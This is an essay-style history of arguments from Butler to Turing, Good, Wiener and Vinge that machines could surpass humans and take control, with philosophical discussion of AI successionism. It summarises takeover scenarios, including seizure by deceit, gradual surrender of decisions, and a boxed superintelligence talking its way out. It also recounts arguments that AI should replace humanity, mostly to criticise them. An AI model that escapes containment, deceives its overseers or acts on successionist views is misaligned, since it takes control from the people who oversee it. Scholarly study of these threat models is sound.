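# Machines surpassing humans and taking control: the early arguments, and what they imply for autonomy and responsibility

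## The question and the four claims it contains

Between 1863 and 1993, a small number of writers argued that machines could come to exceed human intelligence and end up in charge of human affairs. The English author Samuel Butler made an early version of the case, citing steam engines and pocket watches as evidence. The mathematician Alan Turing took it up on British radio in 1951, and two other mathematicians, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, developed it over the next twenty years. Their question is partly about what machines will be able to do and how soon, which is a factual matter, and partly about what people would lose. If machines made the decisions that shape human lives, it is not obvious in what sense people would still govern themselves, or who would be responsible when a decision caused harm.

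Stories about artificial thinkers are much older. In *The Mind of the Machine*, Arthur C. Clarke (1968) cited Talos, the metal man who guarded the coast of Crete some 3,000 years ago, and the brazen head of legend, which could answer any question about the past, present or future. Butler and those who followed him, by contrast, gave reasons for expecting the ordinary machinery that people already build and improve to overtake its makers.

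### Four claims

What looks like a single argument is really four claims, and people often run them together:

1. Ability: machines can exceed human intelligence.
2. Speed: they would do so quickly.
3. Control: they would then hold power over people.
4. Value: this would be bad.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, touched on ability, speed and control in three consecutive sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He inferred that such a machine would design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A reader can reject the argument at any of these steps, though it moves quickly and is easy to accept as a whole.

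One can claim that machines will surpass humans in ability without claiming that they will do so quickly. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler professed to be certain that machines would surpass humans, but he gave no date and wrote that humans would find themselves the inferior race only "in the course of ages".

One can also accept the claim about speed and reject the claim about loss of control. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it worked, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected science to then develop explosively, with medicine advancing rapidly from one month to the next, and thought that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". But he wanted there eventually to be only one of these machines, an oracle under United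 Nations control. It would offer political and economic suggestions, and the lesser robots it designed would take their orders from people.

For control without harm, Butler again is the example. People under machine rule, he wrote, would stand to the machines as horses and dogs stand to people, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. The machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed and repair them. (The letter then ends with a call to destroy every machine, so it is hard to be sure which half Butler meant.)

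Some of the later claims can also hold without the earlier ones. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, thought that people could lose control of machines that did not exceed human intelligence, because the machines acted faster than anyone could follow. Turing saw something to regret even if people stayed in control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 remark that people might keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, but that even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

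These claims need different kinds of evidence. A program that plays better chess than any human is evidence about ability in one narrow field. It is weak evidence about who will hold power, and no evidence about whether machine control would be bad. Observing machines is not enough to settle the value claim, which also depends on what one thinks a human life should contain.

### Intelligence, learning and control

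Machine intelligence means the ability of a built system to do what would count as intelligent if a person did it. The definition leaves open whether the machine has experiences or understands anything the way a person does. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, similarly replaced the question "Can machines think?" because he thought that an inquiry into the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would end in something like an opinion poll. He asked instead, roughly, whether a machine could answer typed questions so well that a judge would struggle to tell it from a person.

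On this definition a system can be highly intelligent at one task and useless at another, so "exceeds human intelligence" is ambiguous. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which later writers call a superintelligence, is the extreme case: it beats every human at every intellectual activity. Some of the arguments about control also apply to much less capable machines.

A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its designer has not wholly fixed that behaviour in advance. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, defined learning in a way that would apply equally to a person, a firm or a machine: something with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. A machine might also learn better ways of modifying its procedure, then better ways of learning those, and so on. Wiener reported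 that checkers programs of the time, which adjusted themselves after each batch of games, could after 10 to 20 hours of play beat the person who had programmed them.

Control here means the power to decide what a system does and to correct or stop it in time to prevent damage. Someone who can reach the off switch but cannot know that anything is wrong until the damage is done does not have control in this sense.

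People could lose control in two ways. In a seizure, machines take power against human resistance or by deceit. The classic case is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, from the early 1920s, in which robots grow in power and intelligence and destroy the human race, apart from one survivor. In a surrender, people hand over decisions step by step, without a fight, until they cannot take them back. Butler already had this in mind when he wrote that if we find we cannot give up our machines, we are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage".

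At least one journalist made this distinction in the 1960s. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*, Burck (1964) included among the public's fears that computers would become intelligent enough to push most people into a humiliatingly inferior role. He listed separately the fear that the neatness of computers' decisions would tempt people to hand over important decisions, including moral and social ones. The second fear could come true even with fairly modest computers.

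Cade described in 1966 how political pressures could lead a government to surrender control to a machine. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser (2012) reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, Cade imagined a government that has built a machine of superhuman intelligence at great expense and wants its advice on national policy. The advice gets worse if the government restricts what the machine may know, but if it restricts nothing, it has in effect handed the country to the machine. A government that refuses to rely on such a machine risks domination by others that do.

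*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a commercial version of the same story. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, because firms without it cannot match their competitors' prices. In time the automated companies trade mostly with one another. By the time everyone agrees that the arrangement does harm, people depend on those companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. People lose control of events in this story without a machine having to defeat anyone first, although one possible ending is a war.

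Many cases fall between the two. In Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, which is also in Muehlhauser's timeline, machines follow the rule "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising the people who resist. They begin by serving people and end up using force against them. The distinction still matters for responsibility, because people who gave their power away had a chance to do otherwise, while people who lost it to a deception may not have.

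### Computers and cybernetics around 1950

To writers of that time, a digital computer was an automatic, general-purpose calculating machine. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) describes how the physicist Douglas Hartree explained to radio listeners that the machine needed no operator once it had its instructions, and that new instructions would turn it to a different kind of calculation. Maurice Wilkes, who designed the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, told the same audience that the machines in operation could be counted on the fingers of one hand. EDSAC had 3,000 valves, and in its early days it typically ran for only minutes between failures.

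Cybernetics was the study of control by feedback, in which a system uses information about the results of its actions to correct the next ones. Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener and several colleagues developed it during the Second World War while working on an anti-aircraft gun. Wiener applied it to both living organisms and machines, which made it natural to ask what either kind of system is steering towards and how quickly it can detect a mistake.

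### The main texts

Muehlhauser, who then ran a California institute devoted to the risks of advanced AI, set out to record each new argument that AI might be catastrophic, in order of appearance, up to 1993. He included novels and plays but left out works that argue only that AI is possible or only predict when it will arrive.

Butler returned to the theme of his letter in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). *The Press*, the newspaper that had printed the letter, later pointed out the connection. Turing (1951) gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. The two latest writers are Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues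 note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Vinge was among the writers who renamed Good's intelligence explosion the "technological singularity".

| Year | Author | What the text added | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler | Machines develop much as species do, and will one day hold supremacy over people | Ability, control, value |
| 1872 | Butler | *Erewhon* carries the idea into a novel about a country that has given up its machines | Control, value |
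| 1951 | Turing | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control | Speed, control |
| 1959 | Good | A good enough machine can design a better one; the outcome may be Utopia or extermination | Speed, value |
| 1960 | Wiener | Machines can act too fast for human correction, so people must get their purpose right beforehand | Control |
| 1962 | Good | Machines could advise on politics, and there should be only one of them, under the United Nations | Speed, control |
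| 1965 | Good | Definition of the ultraintelligent machine; the proviso that it be docile | Ability, speed, control |
| 1966 | Cade | Rivalry between nations pushes governments to hand policy to machines | Control |
| 1970 | Good | Cutting the power may not work; an association should deal with the dangers | Control |
| 1988 | Moravec | Machines threaten human existence, but a culture needs them to survive other dangers | Value |
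| 1993 | Vinge | Locking up a much faster mind is impractical, because it would talk its way out | Control |

Muehlhauser's main historical finding is that these ideas "grew and mutated" over many decades as they passed from person to person, rather than coming all at once from a few great men. A list of first appearances cannot quite establish that, since two people may have the same idea independently. (Cade's warning and D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, in which American and Soviet computers race for superintelligence, both date from 1966.) But the texts do contain a fair amount of visible borrowing. Wiener named Butler and defended his prediction against people who had "pooh-poohed" it, and Good began his 1962 essay from Turing's test.

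Good's idea of an intelligence explosion also has no single date of origin. Muehlhauser places it in 1959, but a note to the 1962 essay refers to something Good had published in a statistics journal in 1951. In lectures in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann had described most of the idea, without using the word "intelligence", when he proposed a critical level of complexity above which automata could build others more complex than themselves.

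Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete. It omits Wiener, whom Critch and Russell include in their own short history alongside Butler, Čapek, Turing and Good. It lists people who raised the alarm, and one reader complained in the comments that it ignored the sceptics. There were sceptics from the start. In 1951, Hartree told his listeners that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". So the timeline is a decent guide to the order in which the arguments appeared, but not to how many people believed them. In 1965, Good found it curious that hardly anyone seemed to raise the matter outside science fiction.

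## Machines as successors to humanity

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, soon after it came out in 1859. He defended the book in *The Press*, the Christchurch newspaper, and on 13 June 1863, under the pen name Cellarius, he applied its theory to machinery. He argued that people were already building the machines that would succeed them "in the supremacy of the earth".

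Nine years later Butler (1872), in *Erewhon or, Over the Range*, gave a longer version to a fictional author. The narrator of the novel finds a country that has destroyed most of its machines, and he translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that talked its people into doing so. Taken together, the letter and the treatise make roughly this argument:

1. Machines change by a kind of evolution. Later machines descend from earlier ones, with modifications.
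2. People do the selecting. They build more of the machines that serve them and stop building the rest.
3. Machines change far faster than animals do.
4. People already depend on machines and cannot give them up.
5. Therefore machines will become the superior kind, and people the inferior one.

### Evolution by human choice

In the letter, which the collection *Canterbury Pieces* reprints in full, Butler's main example of descent was the pocket watch. He took it to be a descendant of the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century, and pointed out that it had shrunk as it improved, just as some early vertebrates were far larger than their living relatives. He also thought that a few machines had rudimentary organs, useless parts left over from an ancestor that needed them. (His example was the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which once kept the hot bowl off the table.)

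Butler wrote that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, whereas the animals that survive and breed are those best suited to their surroundings. This seems reassuring, since people who breed dogs for usefulness mostly get obedient dogs, and it raises the question of why breeding machines for usefulness would produce masters.

The treatise in *Erewhon* answers that people cannot breed machines at leisure, because anyone who turns down a better machine falls behind a rival who accepts it. In its account, machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so people do it for them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of the idea of evolving machines, describes this as people and machines evolving together under market pressure. It quotes the treatise's complaint that machines "have preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material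 over his spiritual interests".

A machine can also become more useful without becoming more obedient. A machine that regulates itself is worth more than one that needs constant watching, and Butler expected "self-regulating, self-acting power" to be to machines what intellect has been to people. The premise about selection is therefore stronger than it first appears. It gives a reason to expect people to keep building more self-acting machines, but no reason to think those machines would want anything that people do not.

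To show how fast machines had developed, Butler compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. The roboticist Moravec (1994) made a similar comparison 130 years later in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He likened industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the time to the simpler invertebrates, and thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power would bring machines to the level of reptiles.

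Machines do improve much faster than animals, but they could still level off below people. Butler had dealt with a similar difficulty a few months earlier, in a dialogue about Darwin that *The Press* also printed. One speaker says that anyone who grants variation and competition must accept Darwin's conclusion "unless you can define the possible limit of such variation". Butler argues the same way in the letter on machines, calling the outcome "simply a question of time" and leaving it to doubters to find a limit. Darwin's defenders, though, could point to geology for a chain of forms linking very different animals. In 1863 nobody could point to a machine that did anything much like thinking, so Butler's case depended almost entirely on the lack of a known limit.

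An obvious objection is that machines do not have offspring. In the letter Butler conceded this, and joked that his contemporaries would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". In *Erewhon* he argued that reproduction can be collective. Machines help to make almost all other machines. Some plants cannot reproduce without bees, and only some members of an ant colony breed, yet nobody denies that plants and ants reproduce. This is a fair point about the word "reproduce", but a plant that needs bees still dies out without them. As long as machines needed human help to reproduce, people could stop them, at least if they could agree to do so.

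Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a machine that could reproduce without human help. Taylor and Dorin recount that he told a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867 of a device full of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels turned at the same time, so the device learned to associate one thing with another. Such a machine "might make others like itself". The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest, so the machines would evolve by natural selection without a human breeder. The talk was not published until 1994, so it can hardly have influenced anyone.

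### Dependence by small steps

Butler's argument from evolution assumes a very long period of development and a machine better than any he had seen. His argument from dependence is probably stronger because it assumes neither.

People adopt a machine because it saves labour or beats a competitor. They then arrange their lives around it, forget the skills it replaced, and more people come to live on what it produces. Giving it up would now hurt them far more than adopting it helped them, and they judge the next machine from this new position. A sensible person would agree to each step, and no one appears to hand over power at any of them. The treatise predicts that the change will be so gradual that people's sense of what they are owed never gets a sudden shock, so people and machines never clash openly.

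To show how much people already depend on machines, he argues that humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost every machine, including knives and clothes, and the knowledge needed to make more. For that reason, even he does not propose destroying them all. After much haggling, the Erewhonians destroy only the machines that have been in use for less than 271 years.

But people can depend on something without being ruled by it, as they do on rain and topsoil. In the letter, Butler concluded that machines are our masters because we cannot do without them. Our inability to give them up could equally show that they are worth having. Moravec also started from this dependence but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1995 remarks kept in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said that "most of us would starve" if people tried to reverse the evolution of technology, and that they should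 instead speed up their own evolution, partly by building "robot children".

Dependence on a system means that people have lost only part of their control over it. If stopping the system would ruin them, they have lost the power to stop it, but they may still have the power to decide what it does. Butler's argument becomes much more serious if the system also starts making the decisions, as it does in modern accounts of a gradual surrender.

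His complaint that more people were "daily bound down as slaves" to tend machines has a similar gap. A Victorian stoker fed the boiler because an employer paid him to, so the employer held the power over him.

### Machines as limbs

In 1865, back in England, Butler sent *The Press* an article called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), correcting a "previous correspondent" who was Butler himself. He now called it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect "their final triumph over mankind". Machines, he wrote, are extra limbs. A monkey that learned to carry a stick had begun to add to its own body, and people have been doing so ever since. His examples include a pocket-book that holds part of its owner's memory, an umbrella used in the rain, and a railway train, which he described as a seven-leagued foot that five hundred people may own at once. He thought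 that bees have a high civilisation, but that it hardly changes because they have never learned to add limbs to their own.

In *Erewhon*, a rival author makes this case against the treatise but loses the argument. In the preface to the 1901 edition, Butler traced those pages to the second newspaper article and wrote that the article's way of looking at machines had led him to a theory of life he still thought "quite sound". He seems to have built only the satire on the first view.

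The limb view clearly describes the machines of 1865 better. A steam engine, like a leg, has no aims of its own, so it makes little sense to speak of its supremacy. But a machine is like a limb only if its owner steers it. A governor keeps a steam engine's speed steady, and a person still chooses the speed. If a machine also chose the speed, for reasons its owner could not follow, calling it a limb would not settle whether it could become supreme. The limb view therefore gets weaker as machines regulate themselves more, and Butler expected people to keep selecting for self-regulation.

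The reply that machines are limbs also fails to address dependence, since people give up their limbs even less willingly than their servants. It also raises a different danger, from the people who own the machines, because if machines are limbs, some people have vastly more of them than others. Butler called the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen", and thought rich and poor differed far more in physical organisation than the supposed races did. The rival author in *Erewhon* has the opposite worry, that machines will make people's powers so equal that the weak survive and the human body dwindles to a remnant. Taylor and Dorin report this as Butler's own fear, but he gave it to the character who defends machines.

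### Whether Butler was joking

Reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin look ridiculous. Butler promptly denied this in a preface of June 1872, writing that nothing could be further from his intention and that he had "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said he was surprised that nobody had guessed which book they were aimed at. He did not name it, but it was probably *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

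If the preface is sincere, Butler was showing how plausible a bad analogy can be made to sound, not mocking Darwin or predicting the rule of machines. This reading fits a distinction he drew in *The Press* in 1863, while defending Darwin under the initials A. M. A speculation, he wrote, is like the view of someone who sees a distant object from a high place but cannot quite make it out, while a theorist has looked until he is clear about what is there. By that standard the letter on machines, which offers only "a few imperfect hints", is a speculation.

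An author's sincerity does not affect whether an argument is valid, which requires only that its conclusion be true whenever its premises are. A satirist who wants to reduce a view to absurdity needs valid reasoning, because he has to lead the reader from premises the reader accepts to a conclusion the reader finds absurd. A reader who does not find the conclusion absurd can then accept it. Turing did something like this in 1951, when he cited Butler's *Erewhon* for his expectation that machines would take control. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) counts Butler among Turing's models and reads Turing's own jokes about machines in the same way, as satire containing a serious argument.

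Butler's argument, as listed above, needs two more premises to be valid: that the improvement of machines does not stop short of human ability, and that the more able kind ends up with the power. With those added, the conclusion follows, and the remaining question is whether they are true. Butler's tone matters to historians because it makes the letter poor evidence that anyone in 1863 was frightened of machines.

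### George Eliot's unconscious race

George Eliot (1879) contrasted the limb view and the successor view through a conversation in *Shadows of the Coming Race*, a chapter of her last book. Her narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold sovereigns and reject the bad ones, and he wonders whether "steely organisms" will one day supersede people. His friend Trost, who believes strongly in progress, dismisses the idea. He argues that machines are "simply extensions of the human organism", that people have to build and feed them, and that "when we cease, they cease".

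The narrator argues against Trost from Trost's own optimistic claim that better machines will need less and less looking after. Each invention also brings into play more conditions than its inventor foresaw. So at some point, by design or by accident, there could be a machine that finds the material to repair its own wear, and later one that reproduces by splitting or budding. By then people will be unable to compete, because most will have grown weak from having nothing to do and the clever few will have worn out their nerves trying to keep up with the machines. Natural selection will then favour the machines. They will displace people without ill will, just as in the narrator's parliament of machines one honourable member discharges a powerful current into another "entirely without animosity".

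Eliot's narrator goes beyond Butler's letter in two ways. The machines no longer need people, who therefore lose their veto, and the new race is unconscious. Its members are "blind and deaf as the inmost rock", yet their activity is as intricate as human language. The narrator supposes that consciousness is an "idle parasite" that accompanies what a body does without causing any of it. If so, a race without consciousness would be at no competitive disadvantage, and selection would not preserve it. A reader who thinks that consciousness affects behavior can resist this step, though a machine might produce the same effects by other means.

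When Trost calls all this absurd, the narrator answers that it is "well argued from the premises". Trost heatedly asks whose premises they are. The narrator replies that they seem to be flying about in the air like germs, and that "nobody really holds them". Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" the chapter from *Erewhon*, but Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated.

### Whether replacement would be bad

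Butler's letter said that people would probably be better off under the machines, then said within a few paragraphs that people should immediately destroy every machine.

The hope of kind treatment rests entirely on the machines' need for human labour. Butler even claimed that meat-eating had added to the happiness of farm animals, but he also admitted that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, and that people had every incentive to bring this about. The reason for the kindness would then be gone. Even while machines still needed human labour, the comparison with cattle would not be reassuring, since owners decide when their cattle die. It is also unclear whether kind treatment would make up for the lost freedom.

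The call to destroy the machines comes right after a description of how much better than humans they will be. They will have no avarice or guilty conscience, and "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place among them". If that is true, being human seems to be the only reason to side with humans. But a thing that "knows no wants" and feels no regret may be serene only because it feels nothing at all.

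In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reprints, I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines took over and people died out. The machines' society might remain as intricate as ever, Good wrote, but it would seem pointless because nobody would be left to find it interesting. Unless the machines were conscious, it would be "only a zombie world". He gave this world a utility of zero, but added that this might be an improvement, because he thought societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in pomp had a negative utility.

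Suppose 95 people have lives worth −1 each and 5 have lives worth +10. The total is −45, which is lower than the machines' score of zero. If the 95 lives improve to +1 each, the total rises to +145, which is higher. So the comparison supports reforming a miserable society at least as much as replacing it. It also gives no reason to build the machines, because on Good's figures an empty planet scores zero too.

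The simplest objection to machine successors is that if they are unconscious, nobody gains from the change. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, arguing that any AI without a living metabolism would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves as if it had experiences but has none. On that view, it may even be desirable to stop "hollow" mimics from using up finite resources. The claim depends on an idealist theory of mind that many readers will not share, but the objection requires only doubt about whether the successors are conscious. If there is one chance in ten that they are, their world would have to be more than ten times as good as the human one for the replacement to be worthwhile in expectation, and nobody could undo it.

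In *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec (1988) expected humanity's machine successors to be conscious. He saw "the beginnings of awareness" in robots' early internal models of the world, and believed it would grow into something comparable to human consciousness. He expected the human race to be "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and DNA to become obsolete, but thought culture would survive. He complained that too much of what a mind has learned dies with its body, whereas intelligent machines could pass their knowledge directly to the next generation of machines.

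Moravec's main argument for hurrying was about survival. Sooner or later something deadly to humans will come along, such as a virus or an asteroid, and later still the sun will expand. A bigger and more competent culture can cope with bigger dangers, which come less often. So a culture that grows fast enough has what he called "a finite chance of surviving forever". This is mathematically sound. If the danger stays at 10% a century, the chance of lasting a hundred centuries is about one in 38,000, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. If the danger starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

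But the culture is what survives in this calculation, and Moravec granted that the machines themselves threaten human existence, so it offers little to someone who wants there to be people in the future. Some philosophers have asked whether the line between humans and machines is so firm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks what "us" means in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it could not include superintelligent AI systems. Perhaps it could, but a broader meaning of "us" would do little for the people who died.

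The other main objection is that people alive now have claims to their lives and to a say in their future, and a better successor does not cancel them. Similarly, a hospital must not let a patient die just because the next person in the bed would enjoy life more.

### Recent defences and rejections

Others have since expressed views similar to Moravec's. Sigal Samuel (2026), in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, reported on a gathering of "AI successionists", who think that AI could become morally superior to people and that it would be wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay from 2025, argues that the view appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and believing that replacement is heroic or inevitable relieves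 that pain. This may well be true of some believers, but it is not evidence about whether they are right.

The most careful defence is by the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017). In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, he argued that once people can make artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, using resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them. He assumed that artificial minds could have every morally relevant feature of natural minds, including consciousness, and that it would be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

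Shiller added to these the principle that we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make later generations much better off, even if our choice changes who gets to exist. Most people already think it wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for later generations, even though that choice also affects who is born, so that the victims would owe their existence to it. Neither choice makes any particular future person better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. He therefore argued that if it is wrong to pick the worse future, we must have a similar reason to pick the better one.

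He hedged the conclusion heavily. He did not want anyone to commit suicide or to force the change on people who object. He suggested that each human generation might be smaller than the last, and that the last people would have their artificial children for company. He thought people may have a right to natural children. He answered the objection that human imperfection gives life its depth by saying that artificial creatures could be imperfect too.

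The argument is weakest in its claim that the cost would be low. Many people want grandchildren, and want what they care about to carry on among other people. Shiller found this attachment understandable but saw no weighty justification for it. But frustrating a wish can still be a cost to the person who has it, even if the wish has no impartial justification. Humans also won't go extinct if some people in every generation use their right to have children, so the thesis describes what would be good if everyone happened to agree. In a footnote, Shiller called it about equally plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which some readers will take as a reason to reexamine the principle.

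*Eigenism* (2026) rejects replacement outright. It objects that utilitarianism, which adds up well-being across everyone, would replace a billion people living deeply fulfilled lives with a vast population of barely happy AIs. It instead asks how new lives would relate to the pattern of lives that already exists, and proposes introducing new minds slowly enough to integrate them into that society. This works better against the argument from numbers than against Shiller, whose artificial creatures, few or many, are much happier than we are. The approach is also awkward because a happy stranger with no ties to anyone surely counts for as much as a well-connected one.

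One can give artificial minds full moral weight and still reject Shiller's proposal. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argued that an AI with no morally relevant difference from a human being would deserve similar consideration, and that its makers would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger. These duties to existing minds do not include a duty to create more of them, much less to remove humans first.

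Shiller's ban on force also protects people less than it seems to. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people could gradually lose their place to AI without anyone violating their property rights. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that an ideology could persuade people to stop setting humanity's goals and let AIs set them. Butler's point about competition adds to this worry. If each person or firm adopts the next machine only because a rival otherwise will, machines could replace humans without force and without anyone having wanted it.

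## Turing on machines that outstrip their makers

Butler wrote before any machine seemed to think. By 1951, Alan Turing had spent more than five years designing and programming electronic computers, and he had a rough plan for making one learn. He argued from that plan to much the same conclusion as Butler, and cited *Erewhon*.

Turing wrote or spoke about machines as rivals to people every year from 1947 to 1951. At first he said less about what the machines would do than about why people refused to consider the possibility.

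### Why people disliked the idea

In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten told an audience of radio engineers that an "electronic brain" was coming. The newspapers were excited and alarmed. Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes press predictions from those years that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that people would end up as "degenerate serfs". Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to calm the alarm, as did Charles Darwin, the naturalist's grandson, who ran the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing was designing a computer. Darwin assured readers that the new machines would increase the need for thought, not replace it.

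Turing disagreed with his director in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. He divided the people around a computer into "servants", who feed it with cards, and "masters", who plan its instructions, and he expected the machine to take over both jobs. He reasoned that as soon as any technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions for the machine to carry it out. Gonçalves quotes his warning that the masters might resist this by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish".

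In a report for the laboratory the next year, Turing listed five objections to intelligent machinery. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, which he thought intellectuals felt as much as anyone because "they have more to lose". The second was a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", like the theft of fire from the gods. He called both "purely emotional" and said they did not really need an answer, though actually producing the machines would probably have some effect on them.

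In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing returned to two objections to thinking machines. The theological objection was that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines. Turing replied that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. The second, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing thought this called for consolation more than refutation, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

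Turing was right that a dreadful consequence is no evidence that something is impossible. But it may be an excellent reason not to build the thing, and his joke does not address that version of the objection. Pointing out that intellectuals have a motive for disbelief does not help much either, because people with a motive for believing something are sometimes right, and Turing had his own reasons for wanting the machines to work.

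### The quarrel of June 1949

The argument became public after Turing moved to Manchester University. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, the university's professor of neurosurgery, lectured at the Royal College of Surgeons against the idea of a thinking machine. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could "write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions felt". *The Times* reported the lecture the next day, and its reporter then obtained a reply from Turing. Turing saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not think sonnets were an exception, though he granted that a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine".

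In a letter that *The Times* printed on 14 June, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He thought that even materialists would feel they had to guard against hostile machines, as Butler's Erewhonians had done. He also wanted people who saw human beings as free persons to ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions, or might come to share them.

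Trethowan mentioned *Erewhon* in a letter two years before Turing cited it on the radio. Turing may have had the letter in mind, but he didn't need it to know the novel, since his mother remembered that he was fond of it in his teens.

Trethowan's last question suggests that machines were only part of his worry. Jefferson had said that likening thought to machinery encouraged "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and weakened the religious beliefs that support good conduct. Both men feared what would happen if people, and governments in particular, came to think of human beings as mechanisms, which could do harm even if no machine ever thought.

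Jefferson's test concerned how a poem comes about. Turing answered in 1950 that if only the machine's feelings count, we could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and by the same standard nobody could be sure that other people think. The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays took Jefferson's side in *Can Machines Think?*, replying that we can know other minds indirectly without being certain about them. He read Jefferson as claiming that a sonnet is evidence of thought only if thoughts and feelings produced it, and that a bank of relays or a group of typing monkeys might produce one without them.

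This is a reasonable reply about the meaning of "thinking", but it doesn't show that machines can't outstrip people, because a machine that feels nothing could still plan better than they do. In the same article, Mays made the more relevant argument that engineers might already be finding a practical limit to the size of computers. Such a limit would have stopped Turing's machines whatever "thinking" means, but Mays's argument turned out to be wrong.

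### A machine that learns

Turing gave two BBC radio talks in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May, he argued that a computer could in principle behave like a brain. A digital computer is universal, so it can replace any other calculating machine if someone programs it to work out what that machine would do. So if a brain is a calculating machine of this kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

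Turing admitted that several of his assumptions were open to challenge. One was that a brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, though the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. Another was that the computer would have enough speed and storage. Turing thought that existing machines might well be fast enough, but that imitating a brain would probably take one at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer.

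The bigger difficulty was that nobody knew what program to write. Turing compared the task to writing about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, where the author has too little paper and would not know what to write even with enough. He believed the solution would be close to teaching.

The details are in the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which he gave on *The '51 Society*, whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing was attacking the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He conceded that an elaborate enough machine could pass any fixed range of tests without learning, but it would give itself away by making the same mistake over and over. The machine he proposed instead would work like this:

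1. **Memory.** The machine keeps a record, in order of time, of what people have told it and what it has said and done, including its moves in games.
2. **Indexes of experience.** It indexes the record by features of the situation. It can then look up earlier situations that resembled the present one, what it did in them, and whether the outcome was good or bad.
3. **Choice by past outcomes.** When it has to decide, it favours whatever worked before. If the precedents conflict, it can start with a crude rule, such as counting the votes on each side, and may later find a better rule for itself.
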